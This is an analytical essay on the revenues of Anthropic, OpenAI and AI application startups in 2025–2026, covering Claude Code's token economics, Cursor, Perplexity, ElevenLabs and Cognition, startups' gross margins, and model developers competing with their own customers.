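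Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $38 billion between December and May. OpenAI's was only $21.4 billion at the start of that period, and it also grew. Some businesses surely switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, but most of Anthropic's increase must have been spending that had not gone to OpenAI before.

### What Claude Code does

Much of the new spending was on software development. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst interviewed for Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money*, calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. The Wall Street Journal attributed the second-quarter results to Claude Code's continued success and to slower growth at ChatGPT.

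When a developer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns the changes for review, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A chatbot can also write code, but the developer has to paste it into the right file, run it and report what went wrong. Claude Code does those steps itself, so the developer can do something else while it works.

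This way of working uses far more tokens. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so the agent's software resends the relevant code and results with each call. One task can take hundreds of calls, and the text sent with each one usually gets longer as the work goes on.

Sacra lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, as $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million tokens produced. At those prices, a chat question of 500 tokens with an answer of the same length costs 1.2 cents. An agent that made 200 calls over several hours, sending 50,000 tokens and producing 500 each time, would send 10 million tokens for $40 and produce 100,000 for $2. The session would cost $42, as much as 3,500 chat questions.

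Actual bills are lower because Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently processed. If that discount cut the cost of the tokens sent by 90%, the session would cost $6, still 500 times the price of the question. About two-thirds of that $6 would be for text the agent reads, and the rest for text it writes.

An agent's token use also depends on the job. Sacra describes a project in September 2026 in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. That is about 220,000 tokens per agent, far fewer than in the coding example. At Opus 5.5's list prices, the whole project would have cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many of the tokens were output.

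A customer's bill can therefore grow without any new users. Rolfes says Anthropic's customers are running more agents, which complete more steps and use more tokens per task. Rolfes's example is Vercel, which helps developers build websites and sells them access to Claude. In Vercel's production data for July, token volume was up 59% and spending was up 37%, although the average price per token had fallen by 13.6%.

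### Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue

Claude Code became widely available in May 2025, and by that August it was bringing in over $500 million a year, according to Anthropic. The investment firm InterCapital puts the annual figure at $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. No later figure seems to be public. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026) gave only the $2.5 billion figure, and Rolfes was still using it in the weeks before the S-1 came out.

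Claude Code's $2.5 billion was about 18% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-February, up from about 10% the previous August. Over those six months, it accounted for $2 billion of the $9 billion the company added in annualized revenue. This is a large contribution from one product, but more than three-quarters of the growth came from elsewhere.

Anthropic might have passed OpenAI even without Claude Code's sales. If those sales had doubled again by 6 April, to $5 billion a year, the rest of Anthropic's annualized revenue would still have been $25 billion, slightly more than the $24 billion OpenAI had just announced. If Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue stayed at 18%, its sales were about $8.4 billion a year in May, but they could have been well above or below that.

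Coding brought in more revenue than Claude Code's sales alone because Anthropic also sells access to its models to other makers of coding tools, including Cursor. InterCapital describes model access as Anthropic's largest source of revenue. But customers use it for many things besides programming, and no published figure shows how much of that revenue comes from coding.

Sacra reports that Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion from subscribers in the first nine months of 2026. These figures don't separate out Claude Code's revenue, because its sales fall into both groups. Individuals can use it on a plan costing $20 to $200 a month, while large companies typically pay a small fee per employee plus a charge for tokens.

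Adding Claude Code's growth to the growth in model access can also be misleading, because Claude Code sales partly replace model access sales. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $100, of which Cursor passes $50 to Anthropic, and then switches to Claude Code at the same price. Claude Code's sales rise by $100 and Anthropic's sales to Cursor fall by $50, so Anthropic gains only $50. Some of Claude Code's rapid growth probably came from customers who were already paying for Claude through another company.

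PitchBook (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of coding by businesses. That share is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's $2.5 billion in sales when Cursor alone was earning more than $1 billion. The 54% may include Claude models inside other companies' tools, in which case it measures Anthropic's position in coding better than Claude Code's.

Large companies were also buying more. Anthropic said in February that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. By April there were more than 1,000, according to Rolfes.

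### The effect of Claude Opus 4.5

You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In their view, people will not leave an agent alone with a long task until it succeeds often enough to save them time, so a modest improvement in the model can produce a large increase in use.

Anthropic's growth fits this account fairly well. The rates below are calculated from the first table, assuming even growth within each period.

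| Period | Annualized revenue | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | $1 billion to $5 billion | 22% |
| September to December 2025 | $5 billion to $9 billion | 16% |
| January to 6 April 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 47% |
| 6 April to the end of July 2026 | $30 billion to $65 billion | 23% |
| August to October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion | 8% |

Anthropic's growth was slowing in the autumn of 2025, then roughly tripled within weeks of the model's release. Claude Code's sales rose two and a half times between November and February, faster than the company's total. But the evidence that the model caused this growth is mostly about timing. Anthropic was also hiring salespeople, adding products and releasing further models during those months, and revenue figures alone cannot separate the effects of these changes from the model's.

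OpenAI's figures suggest that coding agents did not all cross the threshold together. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew only about 4% a month, from $21.4 billion in December to about $24 billion at the end of March, although it also sold a coding agent. Customers seem to have thought Claude was better at coding. PitchBook reports that a later version of Claude, Opus 4.8, scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

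You and Bye compare the surge with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from an earlier model, GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold increase. The next year, its revenue only tripled. On this view, Anthropic's growth in early 2026 was a one-time jump as programmers adopted tools that had just become good enough.

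You and Bye also consider that each new level of ability could bring in another wave of customers, first for larger software projects and then for other office work, which would be worse news for OpenAI and anyone else trying to catch up. They wrote in August, before the third-quarter figures came out. Anthropic's slower growth since then favors the one-time jump, but three months is a short time to judge by, and its annualized revenue rose 14% in October alone.

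### OpenAI's subscribers and its answer in coding

OpenAI's business began with consumers. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by August 2026, Sacra reports, and most of the company's revenue had long come from paid subscriptions. Heavier use by subscribers adds to OpenAI's computing costs but not to its income, unless they move to a more expensive plan. Anthropic depended more on token sales, so its revenue was much more sensitive to the arrival of useful agents.

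Advertising is one way to earn more from people who do not subscribe. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That was about 3% of its revenue, too little to affect the ranking.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, which Sacra says gave it a head start in coding agents. OpenAI followed only two months later, in April, with a version of Codex that runs on the programmer's own computer. It released a cloud version in May, the same month Anthropic fully launched Claude Code. A two-month lead cannot explain why the companies' revenues diverged almost a year later. The quality of the models and Anthropic's larger base of developers who already paid by the token are more convincing explanations.

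OpenAI's response to Anthropic began to work in the summer of 2026. It released new models in July, cut its prices aggressively and put more effort into agents. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses now accounted for most of its sales. The contrast between OpenAI as a consumer company and Anthropic as a business supplier is therefore out of date, although it describes the spring of 2026 well.

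Developers' choices also changed. In the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. A cheap model can process many tokens without earning much, so Sacra is right to treat the ranking with caution. But Anthropic did face pressure on prices. It estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

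Mowshowitz says Anthropic had a weaker summer because users disliked three successive versions of Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5), OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable, Anthropic's more expensive model, had problems with data retention. Sacra reports that many businesses use both companies' models and move work between them as new ones come out. This makes the agents that helped Anthropic grow so fast a risk to it as well, because a customer can move much of its token spending to a competitor without cancelling anything.

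### The latest ranking

Anthropic was well ahead in the most recent reports. Its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarizes. Anthropic's figure was 62% higher even though it was a month older. If partner fees still took 17% of Anthropic's revenue, it would have about $67 billion left, which is $17 billion more than OpenAI's revenue.

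Anthropic's lead had narrowed to about 42% by the end of September before it widened again. Anthropic added $10 billion in October, while OpenAI ended November roughly where it had been at the end of September. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October figure is an early sign that it did.

OpenAI's $50 billion was about 20% below its internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. To reach the $70 billion it had forecast for the end of the year, it would have to grow 40% in December. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its latest model. One early tester quoted by Forlini praised the model's ability to operate a computer but did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that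 existing customers had not increased their spending.

OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualized revenue. According to Landymore, it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, much as Anthropic does. If that is correct, differences in method explain little of the revenue gap. Anthropic listed its shares in November and now has to publish quarterly accounts, but OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so its revenue figures still come largely from leaks.

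## The other 32 startups

The 32 startups other than Anthropic and OpenAI were together bringing in revenue of about $8.8 billion a year in May 2026, roughly 50% more than six months earlier. An established software company is doing well if it grows 20% a year, and at that rate it takes more than two years to grow by 50%.

Cursor, Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition each had annualized revenue above $500 million. These figures come from executives, leaks and outside estimates, since none of the four has published full accounts.

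| | 2025 | Around May 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $1 billion (November) | about $2.7 billion | about $4 billion (June 2026) |
| Perplexity | $232 million (December) | over $500 million | $1 billion (November 2026) |
| ElevenLabs | about $350 million (December) | over $500 million | $700 million (November 2026) |
| Cognition | about $73 million (June) | over $500 million | none since May |

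### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents that can write and review code. Michael Truell and three fellow MIT students founded its developer, Anysphere, in 2022. About 60% of Fortune 500 companies use the editor, according to 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*.

The company directory Komo lists a free plan and three individual plans at $20, $60 and $200 a month, each with a larger allowance of model use. Teams pay $40 per user, and large companies negotiate their own terms.

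Komo reports that Cursor's annualized revenue passed $100 million in January 2025, $500 million that June and $1 billion in November. It reached $2 billion by February 2026 and roughly $4 billion by June. Much of that growth coincided with Anthropic's surge.

Two lower figures date from around the same time as the $4 billion. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, cites a June Reuters report that used company data to put sales to businesses alone at about $2.6 billion. Individual developers would then have been paying the other $1.4 billion, about 35% of the total. According to Sacra, individuals on plans of $20 to $40 a month once provided most of the revenue, so the mix would have shifted considerably toward businesses. 鲍 gives $2.7 billion, which may be an unlabeled figure for business sales or a total from a few weeks earlier.

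Cursor built its editor on other companies' models, mainly Anthropic's. An employee quoted by 鲍 said that Cursor's requests had once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That is hard to believe, because in January 2025, 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $400 million, four times what Cursor was earning. The employee may have meant a share of something narrower, such as Anthropic's sales to makers of coding tools.

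On 5 January 2026, Truell called an urgent staff meeting and announced that Cursor had to develop its own models. By then, Anthropic's Claude Code was competing directly with Cursor's editor. Cursor's engineers built a family of models called Composer on top of Kimi, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot lets anyone download. Cursor attributes more than 85% of the work in Composer 2.5, released in May, to its own training.

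Cursor needed more computing power to train larger models, so in April it agreed to share its data and software with SpaceX in return for access to SpaceX's chips. Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion. SpaceX signed a binding all-stock deal to buy Cursor on 16 June, days after its share offering, as Dina reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The sale closed on 14 August.

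In July, the two companies were preparing their first joint model. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a competitor to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another joint model, Grok 4.6, came out two days before the sale closed. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

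The sale also led OpenAI to decide to stop serving Cursor, because it did not trust Elon Musk's company to follow its terms of service, according to a Wired report from 3 September that the job site Simplify summarizes. Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and OpenAI expected it to bring in more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI set 12 November as the end date for Cursor's access, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*.

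Cursor now belongs to a listed company, so a new edition of the May analysis would exclude it under the same rules. Removing its $2.7 billion from the May figures would raise Anthropic and OpenAI's share from 89% to 92%, even though neither company's revenue would change.

### Perplexity

Perplexity answers questions by searching the web and having a language model summarize the results, with links to the sources. More than 100 million people use it each month, and Sacra's *Perplexity* reports tens of thousands of business customers. Most individuals use the free version. Individual subscriptions cost $20 a month for Pro or $200 for Max, and the basic business plan costs $40 per employee.

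Sacra estimates annualized revenue of $7 million at the end of 2023, $63 million a year later and $232 million at the end of 2025. Growth had slowed to less than 10% a month in the second half of 2025. Revenue then rose 50% in one month, to more than $450 million in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Hwang cites. That implies about $300 million in February.

The main cause was Computer, an agent that Perplexity released in February. A user gives it a job, such as researching a purchase or going through a week's email, and it divides the work among as many as 19 models. A job can cost far more to run than a search, so subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan get 10,000 credits a month and pay for any use beyond that.

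Perplexity also made Pro, its cheaper plan, less attractive to heavy users. Asplund (2026) reports in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* that the company limited Pro subscribers to 200 searches a day and 20 long research reports a month. A customer who moves from Pro to Max pays $180 more each month. About 70,000 such customers, less than 0.1% of Perplexity's users, would account for the whole $150 million increase in annualized revenue, even if none bought extra credits.

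The higher revenue lasted. In mid-April, Business Today's *Perplexity had 4 people and no revenue* (2026) covered a post in which chief executive Aravind Srinivas mentioned $500 million in revenue. In November, he said annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a wire item in 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026). Doubling in seven months is growth of about 10% a month, well below the pace in March but similar to the growth before it.

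Some of the newer subscribers probably came from a giveaway in India. In July 2025, the phone company Bharti Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. Perplexity closed the offer to newcomers in January 2026, and by mid-August its revenue from app purchases and subscriptions in India was about 60% higher than while the offer was open. Sacra notes that this figure does not separate people who chose to pay from those whose subscriptions renewed automatically.

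In February 2026, just as OpenAI was introducing ads, Perplexity gave them up because it feared they would make people trust its answers less.

Perplexity buys access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through Microsoft, under a three-year, $750 million agreement signed in January 2026. It gets models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot the same way, and has adapted some downloadable models itself. Using many suppliers lets it send each part of a job to whichever model does it best or most cheaply.

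Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops for users through Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Amazon accuses Perplexity of entering customer accounts without identifying the agent as software. A judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon's site, but an appeals court temporarily paused the order. The case could affect Perplexity's revenue because its customers have been paying more for agents.

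In August, Nvidia was considering investing in Perplexity, which wanted a $30 billion valuation, according to *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO* (Ehsan, 2026). Perplexity buys Nvidia's chips, so some of the money could return to Nvidia. Srinivas had said in June that Perplexity would go public in 2028 however the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings went, according to *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings* (The Straits Times, 2026). By November, he thought a 2027 listing was possible, according to *Srinivas* (Dobler, 2026).

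### ElevenLabs

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. It began with software that reads text aloud in a realistic voice, for uses such as audiobooks and games. Its fastest-growing product is now ElevenAgents, which companies use to build voice agents that answer customers' calls. ElevenLabs (2026) says these agents can process refunds, renew insurance policies and book medical appointments. Customers include Stripe, Deutsche Telekom and the governments of Ukraine and Greece.

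Individuals and small businesses generally buy monthly plans, while large organizations negotiate contracts. Unlike most application startups, ElevenLabs trains its own speech models. It also pays to use models from the large developers (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*).

Staniszewski said on stage in Paris in July that ElevenLabs took about 20 months to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue after releasing its first convincing speech model in early 2023. The next $100 million took about ten months, and the company reached $300 million five months later, by the end of 2025. Hwang gives figures of about $350 million for the end of the year and more than $500 million for early May.

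Growth has slowed since then. The host of the Paris event suggested $600 million, and Staniszewski did not object. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*, the company reported the same figure in September, and one person told Bloomberg that revenue had reached $700 million by late November. Revenue therefore grew about 9% a month from December to May and about 5% a month from May to November.

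Much of the growth came from large organizations. ElevenLabs reports that they provided 55% of revenue in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Staniszewski's dates suggest total revenue of about $200 million in September 2025, so sales to large organizations rose from roughly $80 million to $330 million. Sales to everyone else more than doubled, from about $120 million to $270 million. ElevenAgents' revenue and the number of conversations its agents handled both more than tripled between February and September, with conversations reaching over 15 million a week. To run its sales, the company hired Ashley Kramer from OpenAI, where Kramer had led sales to businesses.

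Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by 70% to 85% from May to the autumn, depending on which May estimate is used. Over the same period, Perplexity's revenue grew faster, by slightly less than 100%, while ElevenLabs' grew more slowly, by about 40%.

### Cognition

Cognition sells its coding agent, Devin, mainly to companies with their own software teams. Its annual recurring revenue grew from about $73 million in June 2025 to more than $500 million by May 2026, an average of about 19% a month.

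Part of Cognition's revenue growth came from Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor. Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf after Google had paid $2.4 billion in its own deal with the company, according to MarketScale. Windsurf already had paying customers, so the purchase would have raised Cognition's revenue even without new sales. No published figures separate Devin's revenue from Windsurf's.

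A coding startup can also lose its supplier. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude while the startup was in talks to sell itself, as 鲍 recounts, and Cursor's managers worried that the same could happen to them. Most AI applications rely at least partly on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and there is no sign that Devin is an exception.

Investors valued Cognition at $10 billion before the May analysis, and Hwang reports that the company was seeking new funding at a $25 billion valuation, about 50 times its annualized revenue. Cognition has not published a later revenue figure that would show whether the pace continued.

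### The remaining 28

Together, Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition had at least $1.5 billion of the $8.8 billion. The amount left for the other 28 startups depends on which figure Efrati and Palazzolo used for Cursor.

| Cursor's revenue in the count | Left for the other 28 | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (February) | $5.3 billion | $189 million |
| $2.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $164 million |
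| $4 billion (June) | $3.3 billion | $118 million |

The middle row is probably closest, since the database seems to have been a few weeks behind in May. On that estimate, the 28 companies earned an average of about 0.2% of the $80 billion each. If none of them had passed $500 million, as the summaries of the article imply, at least ten of them must have shared the $4.6 billion.

The 28 probably include Midjourney, Suno and Lovable, and perhaps xAI, which were all in the previous edition's top ten, according to DigitalToday. Their individual revenues are not public in either count, but the earlier edition allows a rough estimate of their combined revenue. The eight companies in the top ten besides Anthropic and OpenAI had about 9.5% of the revenue, or $3.6 billion if the total was $37.7 billion. Cursor, ElevenLabs and Perplexity had about $1.6 billion of that, which leaves roughly $2 billion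 for Midjourney, Suno, Lovable, xAI and Cognition together.

The same calculation gives about $2.3 billion for the companies below the top ten combined. If the earlier edition covered the same 34 startups, those 24 companies averaged $94 million.

xAI was the one large-scale model developer in that group, and it was losing a lot of money. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) estimates that it lost 44 cents for every dollar of revenue, before counting interest, taxes and the falling value of its equipment.

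Other companies of about the right size may or may not be among the 28:

- Mistral passed $400 million early in 2026, according to Stanciuc.
- Genspark was at $250 million, by its co-founder's account.
- Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, had about $140 million in yearly revenue in January 2026, also according to Stanciuc.
- Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, had about $90 million, according to Asplund.

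These figures are consistent with the average in the table, but they provide little information about the smallest companies in the group. The median is probably below the average, as it usually is when a few companies are much larger than the rest.

The 50% growth was very uneven. Revenue at the 32 startups rose by about $3 billion in six months, and Cursor accounted for $1.7 billion of that if it went from $1 billion to $2.7 billion. Perplexity and ElevenLabs together added more than $400 million. Cognition and the 28 smaller companies went from about $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion combined, an increase of only 21%, or 38% if the count used the older figure of $2 billion for Cursor. Cognition was growing quickly, so the typical company among the 28 must have grown more slowly than either percentage. Growth of 21% in six months is still over 45% a year, which most software companies would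 be pleased with.

### What models cost application startups

Selling one more copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing. Established software companies often keep 70 cents or more of each dollar after the direct costs of serving customers. This share is the gross margin, and it has to cover staff, marketing and everything else. An application startup has a lower margin when it buys tokens from a model developer each time somebody uses its product:

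gross margin = 1 − (tokens used × price per token + other direct costs) ÷ revenue.

Take a startup that charges a flat subscription and spends $60 on tokens for every $100 of revenue. Ignoring other direct costs, its margin changes as follows.

| Change | Token bill | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | 40% |
| Token price falls 25% | $45 | 55% |
| Customers use 50% more tokens | $90 | 10% |
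| Both | $67.50 | 32.5% |

Cheaper tokens do not improve margins if customers' usage rises enough to offset the lower price. A 37% rise in token spending, like Vercel's, would cut the startup's margin from 40% to 18%.

Charging by usage removes most of this risk. If the startup sells $100 of tokens for $125, its margin is 20% however much the customer uses. But customers notice each price increase and can compare the startup's price with the developer's own.

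Cursor made this change in June 2025, when it replaced request limits with a dollar allowance. The $20 plan then included $20 of model use at the developers' list prices, or about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Simplify. Some subscribers used up their allowance after a few prompts and received unexpected charges. Truell apologized for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges incurred between 16 June and 4 July.

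At list prices, Cursor would make nothing on a subscriber who used the whole allowance. It could profit only from unused allowances, discounts from its suppliers, or requests that a cheaper model handled.

Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates a gross margin of about minus 20% on $4 billion of annualized revenue. At that margin, Cursor would spend $4.8 billion a year to serve its customers and lose $800 million before paying its staff. Nordqvist reports that it had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, so it could have survived for some time. But some investors expected revenue to exceed $7 billion by the end of 2026, and at the same margin the loss would have grown to $1.4 billion a year.

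Komo reports instead that Cursor reached a slightly positive gross margin in 2026. The two accounts could cover different months, or one could leave out the cost of free users. Sacra's figure is an outside estimate, but 鲍 also describes Cursor's margin as persistently negative. So Cursor probably lost money on its sales for most of its history.

A margin of minus 20% could also mean more double counting in the May total. At $2.7 billion of revenue, Cursor's direct costs would have been about $3.2 billion, much of it paid to Anthropic and OpenAI. The 32 startups together may therefore have paid those two companies more than the $4.4 billion assumed earlier.

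Composer could help Cursor break even. If model fees were Cursor's only direct cost, it would need to cut them by a sixth, which it could do by moving a fifth of its customers' usage to a model that costs a sixth as much to run. SpaceX's chips could make that easier, but someone would still have to pay for them, and neither company has published a forecast of the savings.

Perplexity does not publish its margin, but its Microsoft agreement gives some idea of its costs. The agreement's $750 million, spread evenly over three years, is $250 million a year, which was more than Perplexity's annualized revenue when it signed. By November that annual amount was about a quarter of revenue. Perplexity may also buy models and computing elsewhere, and an agent that calls 19 models could use up the $750 million early.

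Srinivas has pointed to a different measure of efficiency, revenue per employee. It almost quadrupled at Perplexity, where revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million while staff grew by 34%. A company that uses bought models for more of its work can improve that ratio and still have a lower gross margin, because the extra cost is in what it pays for models rather than in its payroll.

ElevenLabs should be less exposed, since it owns the speech models its customers come for and buys only part of what it sells. A $33 billion valuation would be 47 times its annualized revenue, while SpaceX paid 15 times Cursor's, on Sacra's figures. Growth cannot explain the difference, because Cursor was growing much faster. Better margins might explain it, but ElevenLabs has not published its margins. Anthropic's successful share offering had also raised the prices investors were willing to pay by November.

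## Whether model developers or application makers will earn the most

Palazzolo took the 89% share as a sign that model developers will get most of the value AI creates in software. Hwang gave two reasons why some investors agree. Most AI applications run at least partly on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the two companies earn money when those applications sell well. They are also moving into finished products for particular industries and office work, where they can take customers from the startups that buy from them.

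Other investors expect application makers to earn the most. They think several developers will soon sell models that are good enough for most jobs, and that competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them. The profit would then go to application makers whose customers find it hard to leave because the software holds their data and fits the way their staff work.

### What Sequoia Capital thinks

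MediaPost says Sequoia favors applications, and the firm's public statements support that. Hwang and The Decoder instead count Sequoia among those who expect model developers to win.

In May 2025, Sequoia partner Sonya Huang said at AI Ascent, the firm's yearly conference for founders and researchers, that "the application layer is where value finally comes together", according to *The AI Ascent Keynote That Redefined Venture Capital* (2025). Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) adds that Huang talked about improved retention, meaning that more users of AI applications were coming back. The Japanese site Timewell summarizes a similar argument by another partner, Pat Grady, who expects applications to generate the most value, as they did in earlier technology shifts. Grady also saw model developers pushing into applications.

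Grady was still advising application founders in April 2026, four weeks before the May article. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that he told those building on the labs' models to start from the customer when looking for a lasting advantage, and to exploit the gap between what models can do and what the largest American companies have put to use. This advice assumes that startups can keep customers whom Anthropic and OpenAI also want. It does not mean that startups will earn more than the model developers, or that models will become interchangeable, as MediaPost says Sequoia believes.

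Sequoia has invested in both kinds of company. It led a $500 million funding round for ElevenLabs in February 2026, Hwang reports, and Sacra lists Sequoia among the four firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. As an Anthropic shareholder, Sequoia may well have welcomed the 89% share, but its published advice favors applications.

### The applications that Anthropic and OpenAI sell

The 89% is the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell applications as well as models. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT is buying an application, just as a Perplexity subscriber is.

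The May figures allow a rough split between the two kinds of product. Subscriptions provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or $8 billion of its $40 billion. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its $31 billion, so the table uses three possible shares for ChatGPT subscriptions. It counts all revenue from the other 32 startups as application revenue, which slightly overstates the application total because some of them also sell access to their own models.

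| ChatGPT subscriptions as a share of OpenAI's revenue | Application revenue of all 34 companies | Share of the $80 billion | Part that Anthropic and OpenAI earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $32 billion | 40% | 73% |
| 70% | $39 billion | 48% | 77% |
| 90% | $45 billion | 56% | 80% |

Applications therefore bring in roughly half of the group's revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI earn about three-quarters of that half. Both shares are probably a little too low, because the $8 billion leaves out businesses that pay for Claude Code by the token. Menlo Ventures found a similar split in what American businesses spent on AI in 2025, with $19 billion going to applications and $18 billion to infrastructure, according to AIgazine.

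Applications could therefore earn the most, as some investors expect, and Anthropic and OpenAI could still collect most of the money. The two companies also depend on other people's applications, since the rest of their revenue comes largely from businesses that build on their models. Some of those businesses are among the 32 startups, so the total counts some money twice.

Revenue shares are also a poor guide to profit. If Cursor's gross margin was about minus 20%, as Sacra estimates, it spent about $120 to serve a customer who paid $100. If all $120 went to Anthropic, and Anthropic spent $60 on computing to answer the requests, Cursor would have 45% of the two companies' combined revenue from that customer. But Cursor would lose $20, while Anthropic would make $60. Training its next model could then cost Anthropic more than that $60.

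Exponential View's estimate of what each kind of company keeps after paying its suppliers also shows a much smaller gap than revenue does.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

By June 2026 Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, starting with Claude Code. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Information, lists agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business as the latest. Anthropic used to tell customers before launching products that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does. The design software company Figma pulled out of the launch of Claude Design in April after learning that the tool would compete with its own, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026).

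The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* (2026) describes partners and customers as increasingly afraid of Anthropic's power. Some startups feared that Anthropic would keep its best technology for its own products. The same week, Anthropic released one of its Mythos models and said it would lower the model's performance for customers who used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. A broad reading of that restriction would cover most application startups.

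A model developer can hurt a startup even while selling it the best model. Suppose a startup charges $100 for a legal tool and pays $60 for tokens that cost the developer $30 to produce. The developer makes $30 on that sale. If it launches its own tool at $70, it makes $40 from each customer who switches, before the cost of selling and supporting the tool. If the startup matches that price, it has only $10 per customer left to pay its staff.

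A developer that competes with a startup it supplies also takes a risk, because the startup can buy its tokens elsewhere. Spellbook, which reviews contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. The ability to switch gives application startups some bargaining power, but a switch like Spellbook's doesn't reduce the two developers' combined 89% share, because the money only moves from Anthropic to OpenAI.

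Investors took the threat seriously before the startups' complaints became public. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that legal plugins for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, wiped $285 billion off the value of listed companies on 3 February. Thomson Reuters shares fell by nearly 16%, their largest one-day drop on record. Three weeks later, shares in Thomson Reuters, FactSet and DocuSign rallied when the companies announced partnerships involving Claude. These movements are better evidence of investors' nerves than of earnings, but they suggest that investors thought an established company could gain from working with Anthropic.

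Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, answered the complaint at a venture capital event covered by the news site Semafor, saying, "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor." Cursor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and June 2026, which supports his claim. But competition from Claude Code also pushed Cursor to train its own models, and it eventually sold itself to a company that could supply the chips.

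Customers also worry about what the developers learn from them. Both leading developers send engineers to help large clients use models, and those engineers see how a bank or a law firm operates. The developers say they will not use this knowledge to take over their clients' business. In Semafor's view, the outcome will depend on whether they can earn more by helping a law firm draft contracts or by drafting the contracts themselves.

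Semafor also notes that Harvey, a legal AI startup, processed 14 times as many tokens as it had six months earlier. That is good evidence of demand for Harvey's product, but Harvey pays its model suppliers for those tokens, so its growth also raises model developers' revenue.

### Rogo and Hebbia

Finance is a useful test because Anthropic now competes there with startups that already had customers. Rogo and Hebbia sell software that does the work of junior bankers and analysts. In September 2026, The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reported that revenue was growing at both companies, despite questions about whether Anthropic and OpenAI would soon put them out of business.

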